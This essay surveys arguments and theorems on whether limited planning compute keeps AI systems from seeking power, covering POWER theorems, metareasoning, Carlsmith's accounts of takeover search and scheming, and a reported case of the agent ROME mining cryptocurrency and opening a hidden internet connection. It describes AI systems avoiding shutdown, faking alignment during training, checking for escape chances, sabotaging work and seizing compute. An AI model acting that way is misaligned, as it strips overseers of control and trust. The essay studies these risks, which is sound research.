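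In the comments on Turner's essay, a reader compared the problem to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will not trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. With only 10,000 particles, the chance of finding more than 55 percent on a given side is roughly one in 10²³. This is a good explanation even though someone could in principle trap more by tracking the particles and moving the door extremely fast. In the same way, the reader argued, "most programs that achieve this would kill everyone" could be a good first explanation of why a real system would do so, even if a careful designer could in principle build an exception. The reader didn't claim to know whether AI resembles the gas. Turner replied that the problem would still lie in how people generate the programs,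 not in the space of programs itself.

Counting works for the gas because almost any ordinary way of closing the door leaves the particles close to evenly mixed. Training a planner is different because it is meant to make some outputs far more likely than others. Bensinger himself says that neither random plans nor the plans of human geniuses are a good model of machine learning systems, though he thinks random plans are closer. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects that standard training favors simple networks, so even a random draw from the networks that perform well would be the wrong model of a trained network.

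Turner's point about the compute needed to discover a plan seems right by definition, because the base probability *p* depends on the particular planner and environment and cannot be derived from a list of possible plans. But the gas comparison shows why counting plans can still be informative. If a planner has little learned guidance, or if its training does not help with a new and very ambitious task, the share of dangerous plans among the successful ones may be the best available estimate of how likely the plan it finds is to be dangerous.

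### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman give a different reason to doubt that AI systems will succeed with long strategies. They accept that future systems may be able to plan over years, but they expect superhuman skill at such planning to bring little benefit. Complex systems become harder to predict the further ahead one looks, until even a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. For example, weather forecasts are much better than guesses for tomorrow's weather, but not for the weather on a day several months away.

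Barak and Edelman contrast real-world strategy with chess, where a program may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every possible reply. The only explanation for the move may be an exponentially large tree of moves and countermoves. In the real world, unpredictable events and large numbers of people make such strategies far less useful. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be much better than humans at engineering but not at running a company. They also expect that an AI system with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people who use AI tools for short-term tasks.

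Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army to argue that processing information is not the key to long-term strategy. If it were, they would expect top leaders to score in the highest 0.1 percent. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for their experience, contacts and charm. A commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* adds that we can learn little from comparisons among humans about what a mind beyond the human range could do.

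Unpredictability would be a more durable protection than a small compute budget. A larger budget lets a planner find longer strategies, but it can't make chaotic events predictable, so the planner might consider a plan for lasting control and still be unable to tell whether it would work. Greater skill might still weaken this protection somewhat. Another commenter on the same essay argues that even chaotic systems usually have some hidden structure, so better planners still make slightly better predictions at long range. On this view, extra intelligence helps most at medium range, where good predictions are possible but difficult.

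A reader of Barak's blog objected that an AI system needs only one long strategy that works, so it isn't enough to show that most long strategies fail. Bensinger likewise thinks many paths lead to disaster, but he doesn't treat this as conclusive, noting that NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once.

Another reply is that a system with no advantage in long-term planning would choose shorter plans. One commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* suggests that such a system could use its engineering skill to break into computer networks and spread copies of itself. The commenter calls this a simple, short-term plan, but only these first steps are short. In later steps, the system recruits people, builds nanotechnology and kills everyone.

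Barak and Edelman doubt strategies that are not "greedy", meaning strategies whose steps don't each make measurable progress. Acquiring resources can be greedy, because every extra dollar or permission counts as progress when it arrives. It also remains useful in many possible futures. If the travel assistant can't predict which flights the airline will cancel, it can't rely on an elaborate rebooking plan, but it has more reason to ask for a larger budget.

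## Do the theorems on power-seeking apply to planners with shallow search?

Several theorems start from the idea that power is useful for many goals. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alex Turner and four co-authors. Most later theorems build on the same model, as Thorstad notes. These theorems describe agents that always find the best option, so they apply to a planner with little compute only if their proofs still hold without a complete search.

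### POWER and "most" reward functions

Turner and his co-authors model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, as Russell did for the coffee robot. The model has a finite number of states, a reward in each state and a discount rate γ. They keep the world fixed and ask what the best policy would do under many different reward functions.

They measure the power that a state gives an agent with a quantity they write in capitals, POWER. Suppose the agent is in state *s* and has a random reward function *R*. Its optimal value, *V*\*(*s*), is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from there. POWER is the average of the following expression over the random reward functions:

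(1 − γ)/γ × (*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first door opens into a room that the agent can never leave. The second opens into a corridor that leads to three more rooms of this kind. The corridor and the four rooms each have an independent random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. POWER in the first room is 1/2, the average of a single random reward. In the corridor it is 3/4, the average of the best of three. By the paper's definition, taking the second door seeks power because it leads to a state with higher POWER.

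The agent's choice depends on its rewards, so the theorems describe what happens for "most" reward functions. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions you can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members fit the tendency as go against it. For example, if the four rooms have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the orbit has 24 members. The highest reward is in the first room in 6 of them and behind the second door in the other 18.

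The proof relies on this symmetry. For any reward function that makes the first door better, swapping the first room's reward with that of a room behind the corridor makes the second door better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favor the second door as the first.

The paper's most widely applicable results concern agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of end states. Shutdown is often a single end state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player might die immediately by going left but reach thousands of other end states by going another way. The paper also contains results for every discount rate, but these require symmetries that few environments have.

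Even for a perfect planner, the option with more POWER isn't always better. An appendix describes a world in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the others its extra options are a detour.

Counting all rearrangements equally also ignores how people choose rewards. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality". We want to know how agents will behave given the choices designers are likely to make, and we can't directly infer that from a count that includes reward functions nobody would choose. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that even a good one may be hard to protect from bad incentives.

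### Caring only about the near future and seeing only the near future

If γ is zero, the agent cares only about its next reward. At the two doors, it compares the first room's reward with the corridor's and ignores the rooms beyond. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent takes the second door half the time, and the tendency to seek power disappears. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes the same point with its own example. In the two-door example, the chance of taking the second door is 1/2 + γ/4, which rises from 1/2 to 3/4 as the agent's horizon gets longer.

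A planner with a very long horizon can also take the second door half the time if its search depth is only one step. Its search reaches the first room and the corridor but none of the three rooms beyond. If it scores every unseen room at 1/2, the average reward, it will take the second door whenever the first room's reward is below 1/2.

If the agents searched one step deeper, only the one with the long horizon would choose differently, and it would start taking the second door three times in four. A developer who counted how often an agent takes the second door therefore couldn't tell whether its horizon or its search depth was responsible.

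The shallow planner's choice also depends on how it scores what it can't see.

| Agent | How it judges the second door | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, full search | By the best of the three rooms | 3/4 |
| Cares only about the next reward | By the corridor's own reward | 1/2 |
| Long horizon, sees one step | Gives every unseen room a score of 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Long horizon, sees one step | Gives every unseen room a score of 0 | 0 |
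| Long horizon, sees one step | Gives the corridor a score of 3/4 because it leads to three rooms | 3/4 |

The last planner never searches the three rooms and picks the worse door about 16 percent of the time, but it seeks power exactly as often as the perfect planner does. Shallow search removes the tendency to seek power only if the planner's value estimate doesn't already reward having more options.

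Tarsney proves similar theorems for decision trees, in which an agent's choices alternate with chance events. His agents maximize expected utility, so they judge each branch by the best strategy available anywhere beyond it. His strongest result concerns a branch that expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money might. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose that branch, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. A planner whose search stops at the start of the branch may have no reason to take that risk, unless its value estimate gives it one.

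### Options that the agent hasn't found

Another appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It points out that some policy would lead you to choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

The appendix then describes a world where the agent has 10^(10¹⁰) possible actions. Half of them lead left at the start and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An ideal agent has more options on the right, where it can choose among three end states. An agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly never find the two rare actions there, so as far as it knows, the right offers only one end state while the left offers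 two.

The paper measures the power of such an agent by replacing the best possible policy in the definition of POWER with the best policy the agent knows. If all rewards are random and independent, an agent that knows nothing about the world gets the average value of a single reward. An agent that knows everything except the two special actions gets the best of three rewards, and a fully informed agent gets the best of five. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average rewards are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, respectively.

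Ignorance can also reverse the tendency. The fully informed agent goes right for three in five random reward functions, while the agent that doesn't know about the two special actions goes left for two in three. The obstacle to finding those actions is description length, since it takes about 33 billion bits to pick out one of 10^(10¹⁰) actions. Search depth isn't the obstacle, because the end states the agent misses are only two steps away.

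Shallow search gives the search-cost argument only limited support, because an agent that overlooks many options may still tend to keep open the ones it knows about. Suppose an assistant knows of one end state in which the travel desk has switched it off and five in which it is still running. It would still have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it had missed a thousand other end states it could reach by staying on.

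Turner includes this analysis in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he also answers a broader objection that an AI could never take over the world because computational complexity limits how intelligently any real system can act. He replies that people face the same limits and have come close to taking over the world. Hitler wouldn't have had to efficiently solve NP-hard problems, for which nobody expects a fast method that works in every case, to supply an army in North America. This rebuts the claim that worst-case hardness makes takeover impossible, since a good enough plan may be much easier to find than the best one. It doesn't show that a small amount of planning compute is enough, because conquerors have had years to plan and large staffs to help them.

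### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that the tendency to seek power requires only a retargetable decision rule, not optimal choices. A rule is retargetable if changing a setting, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Their example is a simplified Pac-Man in which the agent dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If death has a utility of 10, an agent that maximizes utility chooses to die. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it eat the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it eat the apple. Each utility function that favors death therefore has two variants that favor survival. In general, if every setting that favors a smaller set of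 outcomes has *n* distinct variants that favor a larger set, at least *n* times as many settings favor the larger set. For the two doors, *n* is 3.

Many imperfect decision rules are retargetable in this sense. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. If "good enough" means a utility of at least 3, the satisficer always survives when death has a utility of 0, and survives half the time otherwise. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to *e*^(utility/*T*), so it usually chooses good outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes. At *T* = 1, it survives at least 99 percent of the time unless death has the highest utility, in which case it survives less than 1 percent of the time. Even an agent that tries to minimize utility survives under most assignments.

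Averaged over all six assignments, each of these agents survives two times in three, as does an agent that ignores utility and picks an outcome at random. Skill doesn't affect this average, which is two thirds because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

Turner and Tadepalli also cover an agent that draws *k* outcomes at random and picks the best, which resembles the best-of-*N* planner. The theorem holds even for a single draw, but this doesn't show that a small search budget gives no protection, because the agent draws from a list of equally likely final outcomes and can bring about any of them. A real planner has to find the actions that lead to an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

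The difference matters even in the two-door example. Suppose the agent draws each plan by picking a door at random, then picking one of the three rooms at random if it chose the second door. On average, half of its plans lead to the one room behind the first door. If it carries out the best plan it has drawn, it takes the second door 50 percent of the time with one draw, 62 percent with five and 71 percent with ten, approaching 75 percent as the number of draws grows. If it drew from a list of the four rooms instead, it would take the second door 75 percent of the time from the first draw.

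### Weak exploration in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They consider five actions: moving up, down, left or right, and jumping. Suppose that climbing down a ladder is the only action that keeps the player alive. If a rule scores only the actions, most ways of assigning scores will make it choose one of the other four. Most ways of scoring later outcomes will instead favor the ladder, because staying alive leads to more of them. A planner that searches only one step ahead and has no useful value estimate could therefore tend to choose actions that get the player killed.

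They then ask whether an agent will leave the first room if its reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving, so a perfect planner would leave under most reward functions. But an exhaustive search for the best screen would have to check 5¹⁰⁰⁰ action sequences, or about 10⁶⁹⁹.

Practical learning algorithms explore only a tiny part of this tree. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for the items the player holds at the end, such as keys and swords. DQN, one of the algorithms in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so changing them can't redirect it to other rooms. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would be retargetable. If it stayed in the first room because it valued a key more than a sword, swapping the two values would send it out to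 get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much better, and planning algorithms that can reliably find high-scoring combinations of items to be more retargetable still. This part of their analysis is semi-formal and relies on earlier evidence about how well these algorithms explore.

The theory that extends the power-seeking tendency to imperfect agents therefore also implies that weak exploration can remove it. Turner and Tadepalli use this to explain why it wasn't dangerous to train an agent to complete a task in 2022. They write that optimal policies would resist shutdown, but that the agents of the time couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions. This is a version of the search-cost argument, though they expected the protection to disappear. A good learning algorithm has to be able to learn many different tasks, so they expected better algorithms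 to be more retargetable.

They also conjecture that if a decision procedure gets closer and closer to a rule with power-seeking tendencies, it will show those tendencies after a finite amount of computation. They don't prove this or estimate how much computation it would take, which a developer relying on a small compute budget would need to know.

### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Turner defended the use of optimal policies in an online exchange with Richard Ngo, lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. He thought an agent that can already make long-term plans would probably acquire such goals if trained on a random reward function, but a neural network that starts with random weights would probably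 get stuck early in mediocre behavior and never form the concept of a goal. He added that people control the rewards during training, so they might be able to develop intelligent agents that lack the traits needed for large-scale ambition.

Ngo then argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake. If humans followed the optimal policy for reproducing, we would probably be born with enormous amounts of knowledge, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. In an environment like the real world, the optimal policy would be impossibly complex and require infinite compute. Ngo compared optimal policies to cheat sheets, which look like skill only in very simple cases. He also thought people could predict how imperfect agents behave without studying perfect ones. For example, he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he was sure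 that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

Turner answered that researchers often use training algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. Ngo pointed out that almost none of these proofs cover the neural networks people use in practice. Turner also defended starting with a simple model and adding the important details later. Ngo replied that Turner's simplification was so extreme that the model would predict a completely different outcome from the real one.

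Turner agreed that it can be a mistake to infer what real agents will do from what optimal ones would do. Suppose the laws of physics would make any agent a god if it carried out a certain convoluted series of actions. Almost every optimal agent would carry out the series, but a real agent might never discover it, however smart it was. Turner argued that avoiding shutdown is different because people can see that most goals go better if the agent keeps running, and they can usually think of a better policy than dying. A superintelligent agent should be able to see this and find such a policy too.

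Becoming a god and avoiding shutdown are both optimal in this example, and they differ only in how much search it takes to find them. The theorems don't account for this difference, so Turner needs the extra premise that a real agent would find a way to avoid shutdown. He argues similarly in his thesis that an AI smarter than any human would consider that it might be turned off and prepare for it, because people have already thought of turning off a misbehaving AI. It seems plausible that such an AI would realize that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. The argument is less convincing about whether the AI would find a way to prevent shutdown, which may take many steps if the switch is outside its control.

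Ngo remained skeptical, partly for reasons that don't involve compute. The goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward function used to train it. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes, in which case agents could do well under almost any reward function without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important but considered it separate from whether agents act optimally.

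In a note he later added to the exchange, Turner said that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had greatly reduced his work's impact. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for agents that plan using their own internal utility functions, but not for the optimal policies of a reward function.

On this narrower reading, the theorems apply only to the options a planner has found and compares, so they can cover even a planner with little compute. Such a planner may tend to seek power if most of the outcomes on its list require a larger budget or continued operation, but the theorems give no reason to expect this if the list contains only ordinary bookings.

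Thorstad has a different objection to the agents in these models, the "wise fool problem". In arguments for catastrophe, an AI is wise enough to disempower humanity against active resistance, but the theorems model it with simple forms of reinforcement learning that capture only part of human thinking. A planner skilled enough to find a long route to power might also be skilled enough to understand why it shouldn't take that route. Thorstad acknowledges that it might not act on that understanding, but he thinks the case for catastrophe has to show why it wouldn't.

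### A condition in an earlier theorem

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of regions. An agent spends resources on actions in each region, and some actions, such as building solar panels, can eventually produce more resources than they use. The agent always chooses the best strategy its resources allow. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in one region but could use that region's resources to get a better result elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under fairly broad conditions, every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region.

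They describe their results as showing what a sufficiently powerful agent would do, "assuming it could find some way to do it". Finding the strategy with the highest expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment, and they consider assuming that an agent can find it almost equivalent to assuming that the agent knows everything. They accept that the model may reveal little about which strategies a bounded algorithm would find. It also can't show under what conditions such an algorithm would start to seize resources.

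A bounded planner could easily find the power-seeking strategy in the toy example. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, then use that unit to change a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s to change, every optimal strategy burns all or almost all of the bits in a region the agent doesn't care about. A two-step search is enough to find that burning a bit there lets the agent create a 1 elsewhere. A one-step search finds no benefit in burning the bit unless the planner's value estimate gives credit for energy.

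Limited compute can also create a reason to seek power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of bounded agents might reveal convergent goals that ideal agents don't have, such as acquiring more computing power. An agent that already finds the best option without using any resources has no use for more compute. In the two-door example, the planner that sees one step ahead and gives unseen rooms a score of 1/2 gets an average long-run reward of 0.75, and searching one step further would raise it to 0.80. If the planner knows this, it has a reason to ask for a larger compute budget, and it could make that request in a single step.

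## When is it worth a planner's compute to look for such a strategy?

A planner can also decide how much to search. The travel assistant spends time and money on each candidate it examines, so examining one makes sense only if it might lead to a better booking. Computer scientists call such decisions metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason.

### The value of a computation

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each search step as a decision, just like an action in the world. The value of a step is how much it is expected to improve the final choice, minus its cost. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) turns this into a rule for game programs, which keep taking the search step with the highest value until no step has a positive value, then make the best move found so far.

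A computation has value only if it could change the choice. If the assistant already has a booking that scores 90, and no booking with a certain airline can score above 85, it gains nothing by comparing that airline's flights. Skipping such comparisons can save a lot of compute. Russell's program for the board game Othello won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves ahead, while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

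Calculating the exact value of a computation is usually too hard, so programs often estimate it by assuming that each computation will be the last before they act. Hay, Russell and colleagues prove in *Selecting Computations* (2014) that whenever a program using this shortcut would keep computing, an ideal program would too. But programs using the shortcut often stop too early, because it can take several computations to change a decision.

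This matters for power-seeking strategies that depend on several facts. Suppose a request for a higher spending limit would raise the assistant's chance of success by 20 points if the finance department approves requests automatically and answers within an hour. Otherwise the request would lower the chance by 30 points. Each fact has an independent 50 percent chance of being true, and checking either one uses computation worth 1 point. One check alone can't make the request worthwhile, so a planner using the shortcut makes no checks. But a planner that makes the second check whenever the first succeeds gains an average of 5 points and uses an average of 1.5 points of computation.

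Better metareasoning can therefore find strategies that a cruder planner would miss on the same budget. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) trained a program to estimate the value of a computation from the benefit of acting right after it, the benefit of knowing everything relevant, and the resources it uses. In a test of deciding when to stop gathering evidence and make a prediction, the program did 20 percent better than the shortcut on average and stayed within about 5 percent of the ideal.

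### Bounded optimality

Metareasoning takes computation too, so a planner can't choose every step of its search perfectly. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid this problem by asking which program is best. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average over its tasks, as any other program its machine could run. A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, always takes the best action given what it knows, but real machines can work that out in time only for trivial tasks. For example, a chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

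Russell and Subramanian work this out for simple agents that choose among ready-made decision procedures, each with a known running time and an expected quality. One example is a machine that must read the address on each letter and sort it before the next letter arrives. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by the same amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss.

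The second result applies directly to a planner with two procedures, one that compares only ordinary plans and a longer one that also looks for power-seeking strategies. The longer procedure is better only if the extra search improves the results enough to justify the extra compute.

### An easy task and a hard task

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured. In both cases, looking for a power-seeking strategy uses compute that the planner needs for the task, which lowers task success by 2 percentage points. The expected gain is the chance of finding a usable strategy multiplied by the most the strategy could add.

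| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Success by the ordinary route | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of finding a usable power-seeking strategy | 1% | 5% |
| Most that the strategy could add | 10 points | 90 points |
| Largest possible expected gain | 0.1 point | 4.5 points |
| Cost of looking | 2 points | 2 points |
| Largest possible net gain | −1.9 points | 2.5 points |

Looking for such a strategy isn't worth the compute on the easy task, but it can be on the hard one, mostly because the hard task leaves more room for improvement. If the chance of finding a strategy were 5 percent on both tasks, looking would add at most half a point on the easy task, which is less than the points the search takes away. The chance would have to exceed 20 percent for the search to be worthwhile on the easy task, but only 2.2 percent on the hard one.

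More generally, a theorem by Hay and colleagues shows that the average number of computations an ideal planner performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the planner would do if it knew the result of every option in advance. On the easy task, this value is at most 10 points and the penalty is 2 points, so an ideal planner performs at most five computations on average. On the hard task, the limit is 45. These limits cover all searching, including the search for harmless plans, and individual searches can run much longer than the average.

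A small budget therefore gives the least protection on hard tasks, where the ordinary route usually fails and a planner has the most to gain from unusual plans. Developers can discourage the search by increasing the penalty for using compute, as Drexler suggested. With a penalty of 5 points instead of 2, searching would no longer be worthwhile even on the hard task. But this would also discourage searches for unusual harmless plans, which the planner may need to succeed.

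The mix of tasks also matters, because a bounded-optimal program only has to be best on average. If a planner must use the same procedure for every task, always searching for power-seeking strategies is worth the compute only if more than about 43 percent of its tasks are hard, even with the largest gains in the table. A planner that can recognize hard tasks with little compute will do better by searching only on those. Tests on easy tasks would then never show it searching for such strategies.

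### What the calculation leaves out

The table assumes that a power-seeking strategy always works and that the planner has no objection to it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith lists what else would affect an AI's choice. The AI has to weigh how much it would value the power against how satisfied it would be with the best harmless option. It also has to consider the chance of success, how bad failure would be, and any aversion to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying. Carlsmith writes mainly about taking over the world but means the framework to cover milder forms of power-seeking too.

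These factors can easily reverse the result for the hard task. If the strategy works only half the time, the expected gain falls from 4.5 points to 2, which just offsets the compute used to look for it. If a failed attempt also leads the company to withdraw the assistant, and the assistant counts this as a loss of 20 points, the gain falls to 1.5 points. An aversion worth 50 points would reduce the gain to 2 points even if the strategy always worked.

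Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover mostly skips these tradeoffs by assuming that an AI could take over easily and in many ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is averse to. Having many routes would also make one easier to find, so the compute needed to search would be less of a safeguard. Without this assumption, even a small risk of failure can matter. Carlsmith considers Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Takeover would look much less appealing to this AI if the attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting it shut down and its paperclip destroyed.

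The table also leaves out later tasks, which access or money may help with, and counting them would strengthen the case for looking. If a strategy found during the easy task would guarantee success on all similar tasks from then on, looking would be worth the compute once the planner's horizon covered more than 20 of them.

A planner may also find power-seeking strategies while looking for something else. If a wider search on the hard task has a 5 percent chance of finding a harmless plan that always works, that chance alone justifies the 2 points. Any power-seeking strategies that turn up in the same search then take no extra compute to find.

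### Takeover-inclusive search

An AI has to meet several conditions before it can rationally attempt a takeover. One is that its search includes plans for takeover, which Carlsmith calls "takeover-inclusive search". The AI also has to know enough about the world to recognize such a plan and its benefits, but even an AI with this knowledge may never consider one.

Carlsmith describes two cases in which an AI doesn't think of a power-seeking plan. In the first, the AI would have rejected the plan anyway. Someone who goes to get you a coffee probably won't consider taking over the world to make sure you get it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. In the second, the AI would have chosen the plan, so Carlsmith calls failing to think of it a mistake by the AI's own standards. He compares this AI to a sociopath without guilt who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbor, although the robbery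 would be very profitable.

Search cost protects people only in the second case, where the AI might carry out the plan as soon as extra compute or a user's hint helped it find the plan. In the first case, the AI's incentives protect people, as they do in Drexler's bounded tasks, and more compute would not change its choice.

"Mistake" may be too strong a word for some cases of the second kind. On the easy task in the table, a planner that doesn't look will miss a usable strategy about 1 percent of the time. It might have chosen that strategy, but it was still right not to spend 2 points looking for it. The protection is more stable when skipping the search is a good use of compute than when it is an error, because a better-designed planner would correct the error. But even when skipping the search is sensible, it stops being so when compute gets cheaper or the task gets harder.

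It is hard to tell from behavior alone which of the two cases applies, because the AI does its task in both. Carlsmith returned to the framework in a 2025 essay and judges that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for seeking power, at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to say whether their searches include power-seeking plans, but he expects that smarter-than-human planners will consider such plans by default. He also suggests that developers might one day be able to filter which plans an AI considers, which would block power-seeking plans even if they were easy to find.

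### The extra reasoning that scheming requires

Some power-seeking strategies keep using compute after the planner has found them. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it pretends to share its developers' goals during training in order to gain power later. He describes three kinds of reasoning that a schemer needs and an honest model doesn't. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training will serve its later goals. It also has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, it has to plan the sabotage and keep its cover stories consistent.

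A capable model may find such a strategy easily. It only has to infer that it will achieve more of its goals if it avoids modification now and gains power later. It may be able to tell real opportunities from traps with little reasoning, and it can skip sabotage when that is difficult.

Carlsmith finds the reply fairly convincing for the decision to scheme, less convincing for the checking, and least convincing for the sabotage, at least for models only somewhat better than humans. He compares the checking to deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps and control much of what you hear. A schemer that waits too long gives people time to improve their safeguards, and one that checks too much has less compute left for its assigned work and may do worse in training.

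He also roughly estimates how much compute the decision to scheme takes. Suppose a model can perform about 10,000 sequential reasoning steps for each input, and the decision takes at least ten. Scheming then uses about 0.1 percent of the compute that the model could have used to earn reward. For the travel assistant, that would be a fifth of the compute it uses on one of its 200 candidates. The model might not have to repeat the whole decision each time, because it could store and reuse its conclusion, but it would probably still have to check for an opportunity.

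Carlsmith thinks the extra compute scheming requires is somewhat more likely to affect training than the main advantage he considers for schemers, that they can have simpler goals. But he warns that other factors could outweigh both effects. How much room a model has to write out its reasoning, or when developers stop training, could easily matter more than 0.1 percent of its compute.

Developers could make scheming harder by putting models under time pressure, limiting their compute or setting traps that take more thought to detect. Carlsmith notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. The traps seem the most promising, because they don't take compute away from honest work.

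### Compute as a resource worth seeking

As the two-door example showed, a planner with little compute can have a reason to ask for more, and the request may take only one step. The reason is strongest on hard tasks. Suppose the assistant's 200 candidates give it a 10 percent chance of finding an acceptable booking. With 2,000 independent candidates of the same kind, the chance would be 65 percent, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 55 percentage points. If 200 candidates already gave it a 90 percent chance, the same increase would add less than 10 points.

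An assistant that has used up its candidates without finding a booking has a clear sign that more compute would help. To think of seeking more, it only needs to know that somebody can raise the limit. The extra compute would also raise its chance of finding another power-seeking strategy, one that appears once in 10,000 candidates, from 2 percent to 18 percent.

Openly requesting as much compute as the booking needs is harmless, and the travel desk can refuse. The assistant is seeking power if it keeps the compute for later tasks or takes over idle company servers without asking. A tight deadline can remove the incentive to seek power. In Carlsmith's example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers but might not have time to do it.

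Charging the assistant for compute can also weaken the incentive more reliably than a fixed limit does. An assistant charged for each candidate stops wanting more once the charge for the next one exceeds its value, whereas an assistant with a fixed limit may still value the next candidate highly when it reaches that limit. But charging works only for compute that the developers can measure and charge for, and it gives the assistant a reason to look for compute that they can't charge for.

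At least one AI agent has taken computing resources without permission. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that a team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba found that its agent ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training and had opened a hidden connection from its closed system to the internet. The activity set off alarms, and the team stopped it. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the researchers, who write that the agent had not been prompted to do either. They describe both actions as "instrumental side effects" of training the agent with reinforcement learning to use tools.

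The incident is evidence that an agent can find a way to misuse compute without anyone suggesting it. ROME was already running on the computers it misused, which probably made the strategy easier to find. The incident is weaker evidence that planners will seize compute to plan better, because ROME used the chips to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from its own training.

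## How do learned heuristics lower the cost?

A planner that picks at random among ten options at each step has a one in 10¹² chance of finding a particular twelve-step plan. Training changes those odds by teaching the planner which options to try first. A trained planner may also judge a position without looking further ahead, reuse routines that worked before, or recall a plan it has read about. Each of these can make a long strategy easy to find.

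### Ranking the options

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, calculate how much search a learned policy can save. Their method, Levin tree search, builds a tree of partial plans. Each partial plan has a length *d* and a probability π, the chance that the policy would choose exactly those steps. The search always extends the partial plan with the lowest *d*/π, so it tries short, likely plans first. It reaches any plan of length *d* and probability π after examining at most *d*/π partial plans.

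To prove this, suppose the plan has a *d*/π of *c*. When the search reaches it, every branch explored so far ends in a partial plan whose *d*/π is at most *c*, so the length of each branch is at most *c* times its probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most *c*.

| Policy's probability for each right step | Limit for a 12-step plan | Limit for a 24-step plan |
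|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 10¹³ | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.5 | About 49,000 | About 400 million |
| 0.9 | About 42 | About 300 |

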